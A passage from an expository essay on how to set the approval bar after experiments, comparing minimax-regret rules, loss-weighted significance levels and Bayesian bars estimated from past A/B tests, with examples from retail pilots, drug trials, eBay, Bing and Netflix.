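Approving any positive estimate has an expected regret of 0.17s whether the effect is −0.75s or +0.75s. A bar of 0.5s, for example, lowers this to 0.08s when the effect is −0.75s but raises it to 0.30s when the effect is +0.75s, so its average is higher, at 0.19s.

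The proof covers every possible rule, including coin tosses and fractional rollouts. Tetenov published the result for a bar in the normal model in 2012. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) has a quicker argument for comparing one bar with another, in which an adversary picks the effect after seeing the bar. If the bar is above zero, the adversary picks a helpful change, which the chain is now more likely to miss. If the bar is below zero, the adversary picks a harmful change, which the chain is now more likely to approve. In both cases, the worst-case regret is higher than with a bar of zero.

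### The least favourable prior

Statisticians call the prior in this proof least favourable, because the lowest average regret any rule can achieve is higher under it than under any other prior. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (Joo, 2025) describes it as one player's choice in a game, an idea that goes back to Wald. The chain picks a rule, an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks a prior, and nature's score is the chain's average regret. The least favourable prior is nature's best choice, and the minimax regret rule is the chain's best reply to it.

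If nature picked effects of ±0.25s instead, the chain would often decide wrongly but lose little, and it could keep its average regret to 0.10s. At ±2s a wrong decision would lose a lot, but the pilot would nearly always show which effect is the true one, and the average would fall to 0.05s. Unequal odds also help the chain, because it then has a good guess before the pilot starts. If four changes in five were harmful and the effects were still ±0.75s, the chain could raise its bar to about 0.92s and reduce its average regret to 0.11s.

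Joo proves that with any number of options, a least favourable prior needs only one possibility for each option, in which that option is the best. A choice between two options therefore needs only two possibilities. There may be more than one least favourable prior, but for outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, such as recovery rates, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that the gap between the two options is the same size in all of them.

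This prior is used only to prove that the maximum regret cannot be any lower, so nobody has to believe it. It changes with the size of the pilot, which a real belief about the kiosks would not do. If 160 stores took part instead of 40, s would halve and the two effects would move to about ±$3,750.

Opocher notes that worst-case reasoning is often criticized because the worst cases can be implausible. In the normal model they are plausible, since a change could easily gain or lose $7,500 per store. Even if the chain were sure that no change could move a store's profits by more than $3,000 in either direction, the bar would stay at zero, because the same proof works with effects of ±$3,000. The bar would move if the limits were unequal, for example if the kiosks could lose $7,500 per store but never gain more than $3,000.

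### Small pilots and large ones

The normal model is an approximation that may be poor for a small pilot. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated exact regret instead. When the two groups are the same size and each patient either recovers or does not, the minimax regret rule is to adopt the treatment with more recoveries and split the population evenly if there is a tie.

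The rule is useful even in a tiny trial. Suppose a trial has one patient on each treatment, and the recovery rates differ by g. Under Stoye's rule, the chance of adopting the worse treatment is (1 − g)/2, so the expected regret is g(1 − g)/2. This peaks at 0.125 when g is 0.5, for example when one treatment cures 75% of patients and the other 25%. Choosing by coin toss, without any data, has a maximum expected regret of 0.5.

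Stoye found that the empirical success rule approximates the minimax regret rule well in many cases. The two can differ a lot in very small samples and under some designs, such as those with groups of unequal size, and then the empirical success rule can have a much higher maximum regret.

Stoye also found that the criterion leads to strange decisions when the decision maker can treat different groups differently. Suppose the chain sorts its 400 stores into 100 types and decides on kiosks separately for each type. Unless the chain assumes something about how the effects in different types are related, the minimax regret rule uses only the pilot stores of a type to decide for that type. With 40 pilot stores, most types have no data, and the chain would have to toss a coin for them, however well the kiosks did elsewhere. The pilot has less influence on the decisions as the chain sorts its stores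 into more types. In practice the chain would probably assume that similar stores respond in similar ways, but its managers would have to supply that assumption.

Hirano and Porter (2009) studied large pilots using effects that shrink along with the standard error, and so remain hard to detect however large the pilot is. If the effect is fixed instead, even a mediocre rule makes the right decision almost every time in a large pilot, so it performs about as well as a good one. When effects shrink this way, the data from almost any experiment carry about the same information as a single draw from a normal distribution, so the result for the normal model still applies. They showed that approving whenever the estimate is positive is the best rule in the limit, provided the estimate is as precise as the data allow. Joo later reached a similar result without that condition.

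Masten (2023) extended Hirano and Porter's result from two treatments to many. But with three or more, picking the one with the best result is no longer optimal if some results are noisier than others. Joo calculated the minimax regret rule for that case, which requires stronger evidence for the noisier options. This does not affect the choice between kiosks and old checkouts, because with two options only the difference between them matters, and s already includes the noise from both.

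Manski warns that large-sample results do not prove that a rule works well in a pilot of any particular size. For outcomes that fall within a known range, Manski and Tetenov therefore derived a guarantee that holds for any sample size and any distribution:

maximum regret ≤ 0.43 × range / √n

where n is the number of people in each of two equal groups. The guarantee is loose. For recovery rates and 145 patients per group, it gives a limit of 0.036, but the actual maximum regret is about 0.01.

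### The 145-patient comparison

In 2016 Manski and Tetenov compared the empirical success rule with a one-sided 5% test in a trial with 145 patients in each group. The outcome was whether a patient recovered, and they considered every possible pair of recovery rates.

The maximum regret was about 0.01 for the empirical success rule and 0.05 for the test. If the decision covered 1,000 future patients, the worst-case expected loss would be 10 recoveries under the empirical success rule and 50 under the test. The test does worst when the new treatment raises the recovery rate by about 8 percentage points, because it fails to detect an improvement of that size about 60% of the time. Reducing the test's maximum regret to 0.01 would require 3,488 patients in each group.

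These exact calculations are close to what the normal model predicts. When about half the patients recover, the standard error with 145 per group is 0.059. In the normal model, the maximum regrets of the two bars are 0.17 and 0.84 standard errors, or 0.010 and 0.049.

The comparison is fair only if maximum regret is the right standard. Someone who cares mainly about keeping out harmful treatments could prefer the test given the same calculations.

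### Marketing experiments

*Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* (Joo and Chiong, 2025) applies the criterion to A/B tests, online experiments in which a company shows different versions of a page or product to randomly chosen users. It recommends launching the new version whenever its estimated effect is positive. Joo and Chiong tested this rule on simulated experiments modeled on those of a mobile game company. They set the true effects themselves, so they could check whether each decision was right. The rule picked the better option and raised revenue under a range of assumptions about how the data arise.

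An earlier working paper, *The Minimax-Regret Decision Framework for Online A/B Tests*, used data from a large mobile game company that had tested several versions at once. The minimax regret rule led to "drastically different decisions" from those of significance tests, and in simulations it was right more often and lost less money. The paper also reports a cut of more than 30% in waiting time and sample size, but that comes from dividing users between the versions better than an ad hoc division does, so it isn't evidence for a bar of zero.

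The simulations are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the proof already implies that a bar of zero will do well if helpful and harmful changes of similar size are about equally common. If most of the simulated changes had been harmful, a higher bar would have done better. The results are therefore only as relevant as the simulated effects are realistic, and a company whose ideas fail nine times out of ten might not see the same benefit.

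### Does the rule approve noise?

In the base-rate example, a bar of zero let through 450 of the 900 useless proposals. A researcher trained on significance tests would see this as a failure to tell signal from noise.

The defence of approving any positive estimate is that it often lets through small losses but rarely lets through large ones. Kiosks that lose $500 per store would pass 48% of the time, for an expected regret of $240. Kiosks that lose $20,000 would pass only 2.3% of the time, for an expected regret of about $455. Expected regret peaks at $1,700. This defence works only if two conditions hold.

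One assumption is that Δ includes all the costs. Suppose the pilot measures the extra sales margin from kiosks, which cost $12,000 a year to lease and maintain in each store. The bar for the measured gain is then $12,000, so a gain of $9,000 is a reason to keep the old checkouts. Some costs are easy to forget, such as retraining staff or, on a website, maintaining hundreds of features that do nothing. If a change has no benefit, these costs make its Δ negative.

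In medicine, the harms left out of Δ are often side effects. Manski's example is warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots in people with an irregular heartbeat. Trials usually make strokes the primary outcome and treat major bleeding as secondary, although bleeding can be very serious. If Δ counted only strokes, a positive estimate could lead to approving a drug that harms patients overall. Manski would instead estimate the chance of each combination of stroke and bleeding, and weight each by how bad it is for the patient. Many trials do not report their results this way, and then the sign of the estimate for the primary outcome is not enough to decide whether to approve the drug.

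Counting all the costs does not solve the problem of a low base rate. In the base-rate example, a bar of 1.96 standard errors did better than a bar of zero once each useless change lost more than about $1,400 per store a year. The empirical success rule's maximum regret is still the proven $1,700, but that does not help a company whose harmful ideas far outnumber its good ones.

Manski accepts that a decision maker with a credible prior can use it, but doubts that most have one, since Bayesians have struggled for decades to agree on how to choose priors. That doubt is convincing for a doctor facing a new disease, but much less so for a company with a record of several hundred similar experiments, where I would not expect the minimax argument to settle the matter.

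The other condition is that a loss and an equally large missed gain count the same. The proof uses this when it treats a wrong decision as equally bad whether the effect is +a or −a. If the managers would rather forgo $7,500 than lose it, the bar that minimises their maximum regret is above zero.

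## The case for setting the bar by the cost of each mistake

Managers who mind a loss more than an equally large missed gain can still use minimax regret but weight the two mistakes differently. Tetenov (2012) worked out the bar for each weighting in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*. In medicine, other researchers have tried to measure the weights from disease data and patient surveys.

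### A weight on false approvals

Every bar has two worst cases, one for false approvals and one for missed gains. Tetenov multiplies the first by a weight, K, and picks the bar that minimises the larger of these two numbers:

K × largest expected regret from a false approval

largest expected regret from a missed gain

Raising the bar lowers K times the worst expected regret from a false approval and raises the worst expected regret from a missed gain. The best bar makes these two amounts equal. With K = 1, that bar is zero. With K = 2, the chain would give up a gain of up to $2 to avoid a loss of $1, and the bar rises to 0.26 standard errors, or $2,600 per store a year. At that bar, the worst expected regret is about $1,180 from a false approval and twice that from a missed gain.

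The calculation can also start from a test's significance level and find the K it implies. Under a 5% test, the worst expected regret from missed gains is 0.84 standard errors, or $8,400 per store. The worst from false approvals is 0.0082 standard errors, or $82, when the kiosks lose about $4,100. Multiplying the regret from false approvals by K makes the two equal only if K is 0.84/0.0082, or about 102. Opocher gives the same figure for a 5% test and about 970 for a 1% test. For the 2.5% level that drug regulators use, K is about 280.

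| Weight K on false approvals | Bar, in standard errors | One-sided level | Bar for the kiosks, per store a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | $0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 40% | $2,600 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 27% | $6,000 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | $8,500 |
| 102 | 1.645 | 5% | $16,450 |
| 280 | 1.96 | 2.5% | $19,600 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | $23,300 |

The dollar figures are for the pilot with 40 stores. With 160 stores, the standard error would halve and the bar for K = 10 would drop to about $4,250, but the significance level would stay at 20%. So using a fixed K amounts to running a significance test at a fixed level, usually one much looser than the conventional level.

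The same method works for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Suppose half of all patients recover on the existing treatment, and 100 patients try a new one. With K = 10, a doctor should adopt the new treatment if at least 55 of them recover, whereas a 5% test would require 59.

A weight of 102 is hard to defend for a retailer. With that weight, its board would turn down a 50-50 chance of gaining $101 million or losing $1 million. Psychologists often find that people mind a loss about twice as much as they value an equal gain, and a weight of about two would justify a bar of $2,600.

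Sometimes the facts of the decision determine the weight K. Suppose the lease on the kiosks runs for five years, but a chain that turns them down can reconsider every year. A false approval then lasts five times as long as a missed gain, so K is 5 and the bar is $6,000. Now suppose the chain is considering a sign that it can take down in an afternoon. If managers would soon notice that the sign was losing sales but would never reconsider one they had rejected, K is below 1, and they should put the sign up even after a slightly negative estimate. Later decisions about stock and staffing can also make one mistake costlier than the other.

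Manski uses a hypothetical cancer trial to criticise conventional tests. Even in that trial, the conventional test is better than the one with its two error rates swapped under a modest weighting, in which a year of life lost to a false approval counts more than six times as much as a year forgone through a false rejection.

### Weights from the burden of disease

A drug regulator can base its weights on data, because public health researchers have measured how much harm diseases and side effects do. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) used such data to calculate a separate significance level for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

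They assume that a drug either has no benefit and causes side effects, or improves the outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation, and they give the two possibilities equal odds. A false approval costs each patient 0.07 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), which is their estimate of the average burden of adverse effects from medical treatment. Missing a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease:

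severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

This comes to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo multiply both costs by the number of people with the disease. They also count the harm an ineffective drug does to patients in the trial, and the harm to everyone else from waiting while a larger trial recruits. They then choose the trial size and the bar together to minimise the expected total.

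For a trial of a given size, the best bar in standard errors is

T/s = d/2 − ln(severity / 0.07) / d

where d is the benefit of a drug that works, measured in standard errors, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the midpoint between no benefit and the full benefit. If the two mistakes cost the same, a regulator should approve any drug with an estimate above the midpoint, because that estimate is more likely to come from a drug that works. The second term lowers the bar when missing a good drug costs more.

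For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so d is 2.83 and the midpoint is 1.42. The second term lowers the bar by about 0.83 to 0.59, which gives a significance level of 27.9%. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group and the midpoint is 2.17. The second term raises the bar by 0.08 to 2.25, which gives a significance level of 1.2%.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Bar, in standard errors | One-sided level |
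|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.59 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 0.97 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 1.52 | 6.4% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.15 | 1,905 | 1.71 | 4.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 2.22 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the significance level is looser than the standard 2.5%. The exceptions are prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, with 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

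The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, especially that a drug is as likely to work as not. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best significance level would be 51.2%. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas, the trial would shrink to about 690 patients per group, and the bar would be slightly below zero, so the regulator would approve some drugs that did worse than the placebo in the trial. If only 10% of the drugs worked, the same formulas give a trial of about 1,670 patients per group and a level of about 4%.

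A looser bar would also lower the share of tested drugs that work, as the incentive defence of strict tests implies. At a significance level of 27.9%, testing a useless drug is profitable on average whenever approval is worth more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial. If a regulator adopted this level because half of all drugs work, that share might soon fall far below half.

Another weak point is that Montazerhodjat and Lo set the cost of missing a good drug equal to the whole burden of the disease. This treats every drug that works as a cure, although they assume a benefit of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best significance level would again be about 4%.

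The level for prostate cancer is strict for a different reason. The two mistakes cost nearly the same there (0.05 and 0.07), so the bar is close to the midpoint between zero and the full benefit, and that midpoint is high because the trial is so large. With 1,000 patients per group, the same costs would give a level of about 6%. The bar falls near the midpoint only because Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a drug has either no benefit or the full benefit. A drug half as good as they assume would fail the prostate cancer test about half the time, and their total leaves out that loss.

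### Weights from patients

Burden-of-disease data measure the average harm of an illness, but patients with the same illness may disagree about which risks are worth taking. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices with different risks of death and complications and different gains in years of life. The answers show how much benefit patients want in return for a given risk.

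Chaudhuri and colleagues then considered a device that raises the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by 10 points. If it works, it also gives patients an extra year of life, with marked limits on physical activity. By the patients' own valuations, receiving the device when it does not work is 3.52 times as bad as missing it when it does. The trial has 600 patients in each group, and a device that works has an effect of about 2.8 standard errors on its main outcome, death or a hospital stay for heart failure. With equal odds that the device works, the bar is

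2.8/2 + ln(3.52)/2.8 = 1.40 + 0.45 = 1.85 standard errors

This corresponds to a level of 3.2%, slightly looser than the standard 2.5%, and raises the power from 80% to 83.2%. As with prostate cancer, the midpoint accounts for most of the bar's height. If patients had thought the two mistakes equally bad, the level would still have been only 8%.

The best level depends heavily on the device's risks. It would be 7.7% if the device raised complications by 5 points instead of 10, and 1.3% if it raised them by 12.5 points. At 15 points, the average patient would not want the device even if it worked, so there would be no reason to run a trial.

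The level also depends on which patients the regulator has in mind. It is 9.4% for a more risk-tolerant group, which included many people who already had a cardiac device. The more risk-averse group would not want the device even if it worked. No single level suits both groups, but risk-averse patients can decline the device if it is approved. That favours the looser level, provided doctors explain how weak the evidence is.

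Surveys like this are a better basis for weights than a regulator's intuition, but the people who design them have interests too. Six device makers and the FDA paid for this study, and several of its authors worked for them. Device makers benefit from a lower bar, so outsiders should check which risks and benefits the survey includes as carefully as they check the statistics.

### Penalising large regrets

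K changes how much a loss counts relative to a missed gain. Another option is to weight the two equally and average the square of regret, as *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* does. This replaces the all-or-nothing decision at a sharp bar with a rollout to a fraction of the population.

To see why, suppose the kiosks either gain or lose an amount a in every store, and after the pilot the chain puts the chance that they help at p. If it installs them in a share f of its stores, its regret per store is a(1 − f) if they help and af if they do harm. The ordinary average of the two changes at a constant rate as f rises, so the best f is always 0 or 1. With squared regret, the average is

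a² × [p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²]

and this is lowest when f = p. A chain that is 70% sure the kiosks help should put them in 70% of its stores.

Here p depends on the prior. For the minimax version of this criterion, the least favourable prior gives equal odds to effects of +1.23 and −1.23 standard errors, and the rule is

share of stores = exp(2.46 × X/s) / (1 + exp(2.46 × X/s))

If the pilot estimates a gain of $2,000 per store, the chain installs kiosks in 62% of the 360 remaining stores, or 223 stores. If it estimates a gain of $10,000, the chain installs them in 92%. If it estimates a loss of $5,000, the chain still installs them in 23%, or 81 stores.

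The fractional rule also removes the sudden jump at the bar. Suppose a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, and a success does as much good as a failure does harm. Under the empirical success rule, everybody gets the treatment, but nobody would if one success had been a failure. Under the fractional rule, the same change lowers the share treated only from 54% to 46%.

This steadiness raises average regret. If the kiosks' true gain is $10,000 per store, expected regret is about $2,100 under the fractional rule and $1,600 with a bar of zero. But the fractional rule lowers the chance of regret above $9,500 from 16% to 1.4%.

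Under squared regret, for any sharp bar, some fractional rule does better if there is a limit on how large the effect can be. Suppose the chain always keeps 1% of its stores on the option it has turned down. This adds almost nothing to the squared regret when the decision is right, because the square of 1% is tiny, and it cuts the squared regret by about 2% when the decision is wrong. The chain's expected squared regret therefore falls unless its chance of a wrong decision is below 0.5%, in which case it can hold back a smaller share.

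Opocher doubts that a policymaker would ever assign a policy to a whole population at random. A retailer has less difficulty because it can install kiosks in only some stores, but it may pay fixed costs for software and training however few it buys. The case for squaring is also weaker for an organisation that makes hundreds of small decisions, because its good and bad luck will largely cancel out, and stronger for a decision that could threaten the whole company.

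### Pricing one metric against another

The effect Δ is a single number, but many changes help on one measure and hurt on another. Kiosks might raise profits but annoy customers. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) addresses this problem in Amazon's supply chain experiments, where a new policy may increase revenue but require more investment in stock. Amazon used to test each metric separately for significance, which gave managers no way to combine the results.

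Ng and Imbens ask managers to set a price for each metric. They combine the new experiment with a prior to get the posterior mean of each effect, multiply it by its price and add up the results:

value of the change = sum of (price × posterior mean effect)

If launching and rolling back cost the same, the company should launch when the value is positive. Suppose the chain expects kiosks to add $6,000 to a store's profits and take two points off its customer satisfaction score. The kiosks are worth $4,000 per store if a point is worth $1,000, but they lose $2,000 if a point is worth $4,000. They break even at $3,000 a point, so managers only have to agree whether a point is worth more or less than that.

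Ng and Imbens apply the method to two real experiments. In the first, the policy made both metrics worse, so it should be rolled back at any reasonable prices. In the second, the policy improved customer experience but required investment, so the company should launch it if willing to invest at least 100 units for each unit of improvement. Setting a very high price on a metric can also protect it, because almost any harm to that metric then blocks the launch.

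Their formula needs a correction when the two costs differ. It counts the value of the change twice, as a benefit of launching and as a loss from rolling back, so it gives the cost of launching half the weight it should. A change worth $6,000 that cost $10,000 to launch and nothing to roll back would pass.

The prices can come from managers' judgement, past decisions or a forecast of how each metric affects future revenue. Ng and Imbens point out a problem with each. Managers disagree with one another. Past decisions may have been bad, or so inconsistent that no set of prices fits them all. A forecast is more objective, but often nobody can check its accuracy.

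### Whose weights?

The usual objection to all these methods is that people will never agree on the weights. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention patients dying of pancreatic cancer, who may care little about side effects, and drug companies, whose shareholders would bear the cost of wrongful-death lawsuits. They propose an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and regulators to estimate the cost of each mistake, and would leave the final decision to FDA officials. Such a board would attract lobbying. The 2.5% level is arbitrary, but a sponsor needs special evidence to argue that its product deserves a different one.

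Supporters of weights reply that a conventional bar already contains weights, which nobody has defended. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the FDA puts too much emphasis on the harm it does by approving a drug and too little on the harm it does by withholding one, partly to avoid blame. The bar of zero also contains a weight. Manski favours regret because it treats the two error probabilities symmetrically, which amounts to choosing K = 1.

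This reply establishes that no bar is neutral, but it doesn't show which weights the users of a bar hold. In Tetenov's framework, a 2.5% level means that a false approval counts 280 times as much as an equally large missed gain. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's, the same level with 90% power is best when a false approval harms a patient about three times as much as missing an effective drug. The ratios differ mainly because Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug has either its full benefit or none. A regulator could also weight both mistakes equally and still choose 2.5%, because it believes that most drugs fail or wants to deter sponsors from testing useless ones. Pointing to an implied K of 280 is therefore a fair challenge to a regulator with no other reason for its bar, but it doesn't prove that the regulator is irrational.

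People often don't have to choose the weight K exactly, because they can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. If the estimate is +$10,000 per store (one standard error), the chain should install the kiosks for any K below about 15, so managers who disagree about whether K is 2 or 10 would make the same choice. If the estimate is +$5,000, the limit is about 3.8, and the managers would have to resolve their disagreement first.

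## The case for learning the bar from past experiments

Tetenov's weighted bars still guard against worst cases, and Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs work. An organisation with a long history of experiments can do better by estimating from its records how often changes help and by how much. Bayesian researchers, many of them at internet companies that run thousands of tests a year, use such records to set the bar.

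### Approving on the posterior mean

After the pilot, the chain can use Bayes' rule to combine its prior for changes like this one with the pilot's estimate. The mean of the resulting distribution, called the posterior mean, is the gain the chain should expect from a rollout. A chain that wants the highest expected payoff should therefore approve whenever the posterior mean is positive.

If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

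posterior mean = (v × X + s² × m) / (v + s²)

The noisier the pilot, the closer the posterior mean stays to m. It is exactly zero when X equals

T = −m × s² / v

so this is the bar. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, found it by minimising the average loss over all possible bars, and Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derived it from the posterior mean.

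For the pilot with 40 stores, where s is $10,000, different priors give very different bars.

| Average effect of past changes | Standard deviation of effects | Share of changes that help | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$5,000 | $5,000 | 16% | $20,000 (2.0 standard errors) |
| −$5,000 | $10,000 | 31% | $5,000 (0.5 standard errors) |
| $0 | any | 50% | $0 |
| +$5,000 | $10,000 | 69% | −$5,000 (−0.5 standard errors) |

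The Bayesian rule is the same as the empirical success rule if gains and losses balance on average. If changes usually help, the chain should install the kiosks even after a slightly disappointing pilot.

The first two rows have the same average effect, but the bar differs by a factor of four because the effects in one row are more spread out. When effects vary little, large gains are rare, so an estimate of +$10,000 is mostly luck and the posterior mean is −$2,000. The same estimate gives a posterior mean of +$2,500 when effects vary more.

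If the standard deviation of the effects equals the standard error of the pilot, the best one-sided significance level is the share of changes that help. That level is 31% in the table's second row. In that case, a 5% test would be best only for a chain where one change in twenty helps.

The Bayesian bar also falls faster than a significance test's bar as the pilot grows. With 160 stores, the standard error halves. That halves the bar for a 2.5% test, from $19,600 to $9,800, but cuts the Bayesian bar from $20,000 to $5,000, because the Bayesian bar is proportional to the square of the standard error. The record of past changes therefore matters less when the pilot is large.

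### Estimating the prior from earlier tests

The chain cannot see the true effects of its past changes, only estimates of them. The estimates vary more than the effects do, because each contains random error. If all the pilots had the same standard error,

variance of past estimates = v + s²

and the chain can find v by subtraction. Suppose it has run fifty pilots with a standard error of $10,000 and an average estimate of −$5,000. If the estimates have a standard deviation of $14,100, the effects have one of $10,000 and the bar is $5,000. If the estimates have a standard deviation of $11,200, the effects have one of $5,000 and the bar is $20,000.

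A modest difference in the record therefore moves the bar a long way. The chain would mistake one of these cases for the other about one time in eight with fifty pilots, and about one time in four with twenty. The estimates might even vary less than random error alone would make them vary. In that case v would be zero or negative, and the chain would never approve anything. If the true standard deviation of effects is $5,000, this happens in nearly 30% of records with twenty pilots.

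Companies with thousands of tests have less trouble. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe several ways to use such a record. A company can choose a family of distributions, such as the normal, and find the member of it that makes the past estimates most likely. It can also skip the prior and work from the histogram of past estimates, using a result known as Tweedie's formula:

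posterior mean = X + s² × (slope of the logarithm of the histogram at X)

For a large positive estimate, the slope is usually negative because small estimates are more common than large ones. Such an estimate is more likely to come from a small effect with good luck than from a large effect with bad luck, so the formula lowers it.

A third approach is to split the participants of every past test into two random halves, each with its own treatment and control group, and see how well the estimate from one half predicts the estimate from the other. If the second half's estimates average $2,500 in tests where the first half's estimate is $10,000, then $2,500 is the gain to expect after a $10,000 estimate from a test the size of one half.

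### The winner's curse

Most changes that clear the bar do so partly because they are good and partly because their pilots were lucky. Their estimates are therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If true effects average −$5,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, the changes that clear a bar of 1.96 standard errors have an average estimate of $25,300 and an average true effect of $10,200. With a bar of zero, the average estimate is $9,700 and the average true effect is $2,300.

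The chain still gains from these approvals on average, so the winner's curse is not a reason to avoid them. But if its managers add up the winners' estimates to tell the board what the experiments earned, they will report between two and a half and four times the true figure. Posterior means don't have this bias if the prior is right, because they are already adjusted for luck.

The curse can also bias the prior. If the chain recorded only the changes with positive estimates, the recorded average would be +$9,700 instead of −$5,000, and the chain would conclude that almost any new proposal deserves approval. The method therefore needs a record of every test, including the failures.

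### Records at eBay and Bing

Goldberg, who worked at eBay, and Johndrow applied the method to the estimated revenue effects of eBay's 2016 A/B tests. The estimates clustered near zero, with many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so Goldberg and Johndrow used a Student t distribution as the prior. It resembles the normal but has fatter tails, and extreme effects are more common when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The fitted prior had a mean of −0.02% of revenue and 2.31 degrees of freedom. For a test with a typical standard error of 0.30%, the best bar was 0.04%, which corresponds to a significance level of 45%.

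They then asked why eBay might still want a 5% test. Teams often modify a failed feature and retest it, and about one feature in a hundred went through nine or more tests in 2016. A useless feature tested nine times at a 45% level would almost certainly pass at least once. Dividing 45% by nine gives 5%, so the conventional level might be a rough guard against repeated attempts.

Goldberg and Johndrow found that combining all the tests of a feature is a better guard. If the tests are equally precise and the modifications make no difference, the bar for the latest estimate is the usual bar minus the sum of the earlier estimates. For example, if the usual bar is $5,000 per store and kiosks lost $5,000 per store in a first pilot, a second pilot would have to show a gain of $10,000 per store. When Goldberg and Johndrow pooled eBay's tests this way, the best level was still about 46%. They also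 found some evidence that modifications improved features slightly, which this calculation leaves out.

Effects at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, have even fatter tails. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied about 1,505 of its experiments and estimated between one and two degrees of freedom. The prior in their 2019 guide has 1.31 degrees of freedom and a scale, roughly the size of a typical effect, of 0.003%. That is far smaller than the standard error of a test with 20 million users, which is 0.0224%. Nearly all changes to Bing therefore have effects too small for even a huge test to detect, but a few have very large effects. One idea that nobody had rated highly raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

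With such a prior, a company should discount a moderate estimate almost entirely and a very large one hardly at all. The bar then depends heavily on the cost of adopting a change. The next table compares the bars that Azevedo and colleagues calculated with those from a normal prior with about the same mean and variance.

| Cost of adoption, as a change in the metric | Bar with fat tails, in standard errors | Bar with a normal prior |
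|---|---|---|
| none | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 1.2 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 5.7 |

The right significance level for approving a change is 32% if the change is free, but 0.85% if it costs just 0.01%, which is stricter than the usual 2.5%. Learning from past experiments therefore does not always lead to a low bar. Using a normal prior, which has the wrong shape, would also lead to approving too many changes with a small cost and rejecting outstanding ones with a larger cost.

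Fat tails also affect how a company should divide its users among tests. Under a thin-tailed prior, a few large tests are best, because a small test's result will rarely change anyone's mind and so is nearly worthless. If most of the gain comes from a few enormous successes, small tests are enough to spot them. The model's dividing line is a prior with about three degrees of freedom, and Bing's is well below that. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's average test was larger than necessary and that running more, smaller tests would raise the gains almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested. Bing could test 20% more ideas by no longer screening them beforehand. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, calls running many small tests the "lean" strategy.

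### The level that maximises returns at Netflix

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues did a similar analysis at Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024). They proved that for any prior, and for any attitude to risk in which more is better, approving on the posterior expectation is the same as approving when the p-value is below some threshold. A company can therefore keep its testing software and change only the significance level. For a test with 5 million users in one of Netflix's programmes, the best level was closer to 50% than to 5%. In simulations with similar priors, a bar of 1.96 standard errors lost up to nearly 80% of the returns, depending on the number of ideas and users.

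They also calculated what would justify a 5% level. Launching a change would have to cost about nine times the average loss from an idea, a cost they put at roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. Some launches do cost that much. Alternatively, Netflix would have to weigh losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Tetenov's minimax calculation gave a ratio of 102 for the same level, so two quite different methods both imply an extreme aversion to loss.

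Sudijono and colleagues worked out the expected return from testing a typical idea on any given number of users, assuming that Netflix launches it only if the posterior mean is positive. They then searched for the split of users among tests that gave the highest total return. With a pool of 250 million users, each in one test at a time, the best plan gave every tested idea the same number of users and ran several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix does now. This was true even with a normal prior, so fat tails are not the only reason to run many small tests. When three programmes shared the pool, the best split was 112, 89 and 49 million users.

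The result assumes that Netflix could find that many more ideas as good as its current ones. Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge that quality may fall, and leave out most costs of generating ideas. When they added a fixed cost to each test, the best number of tests was still at least several times the current number.

A common objection to a loose significance level is that false approvals mislead engineers, who then build new features on old ones that never worked. Sudijono and colleagues reply that launching a change and learning from it are separate decisions. Netflix could launch on a weak positive result and still reserve further investment for ideas that pass a strict test. Sudijono and colleagues know of little research on how much false approvals slow later innovation, so it's hard to say how much this objection should count.

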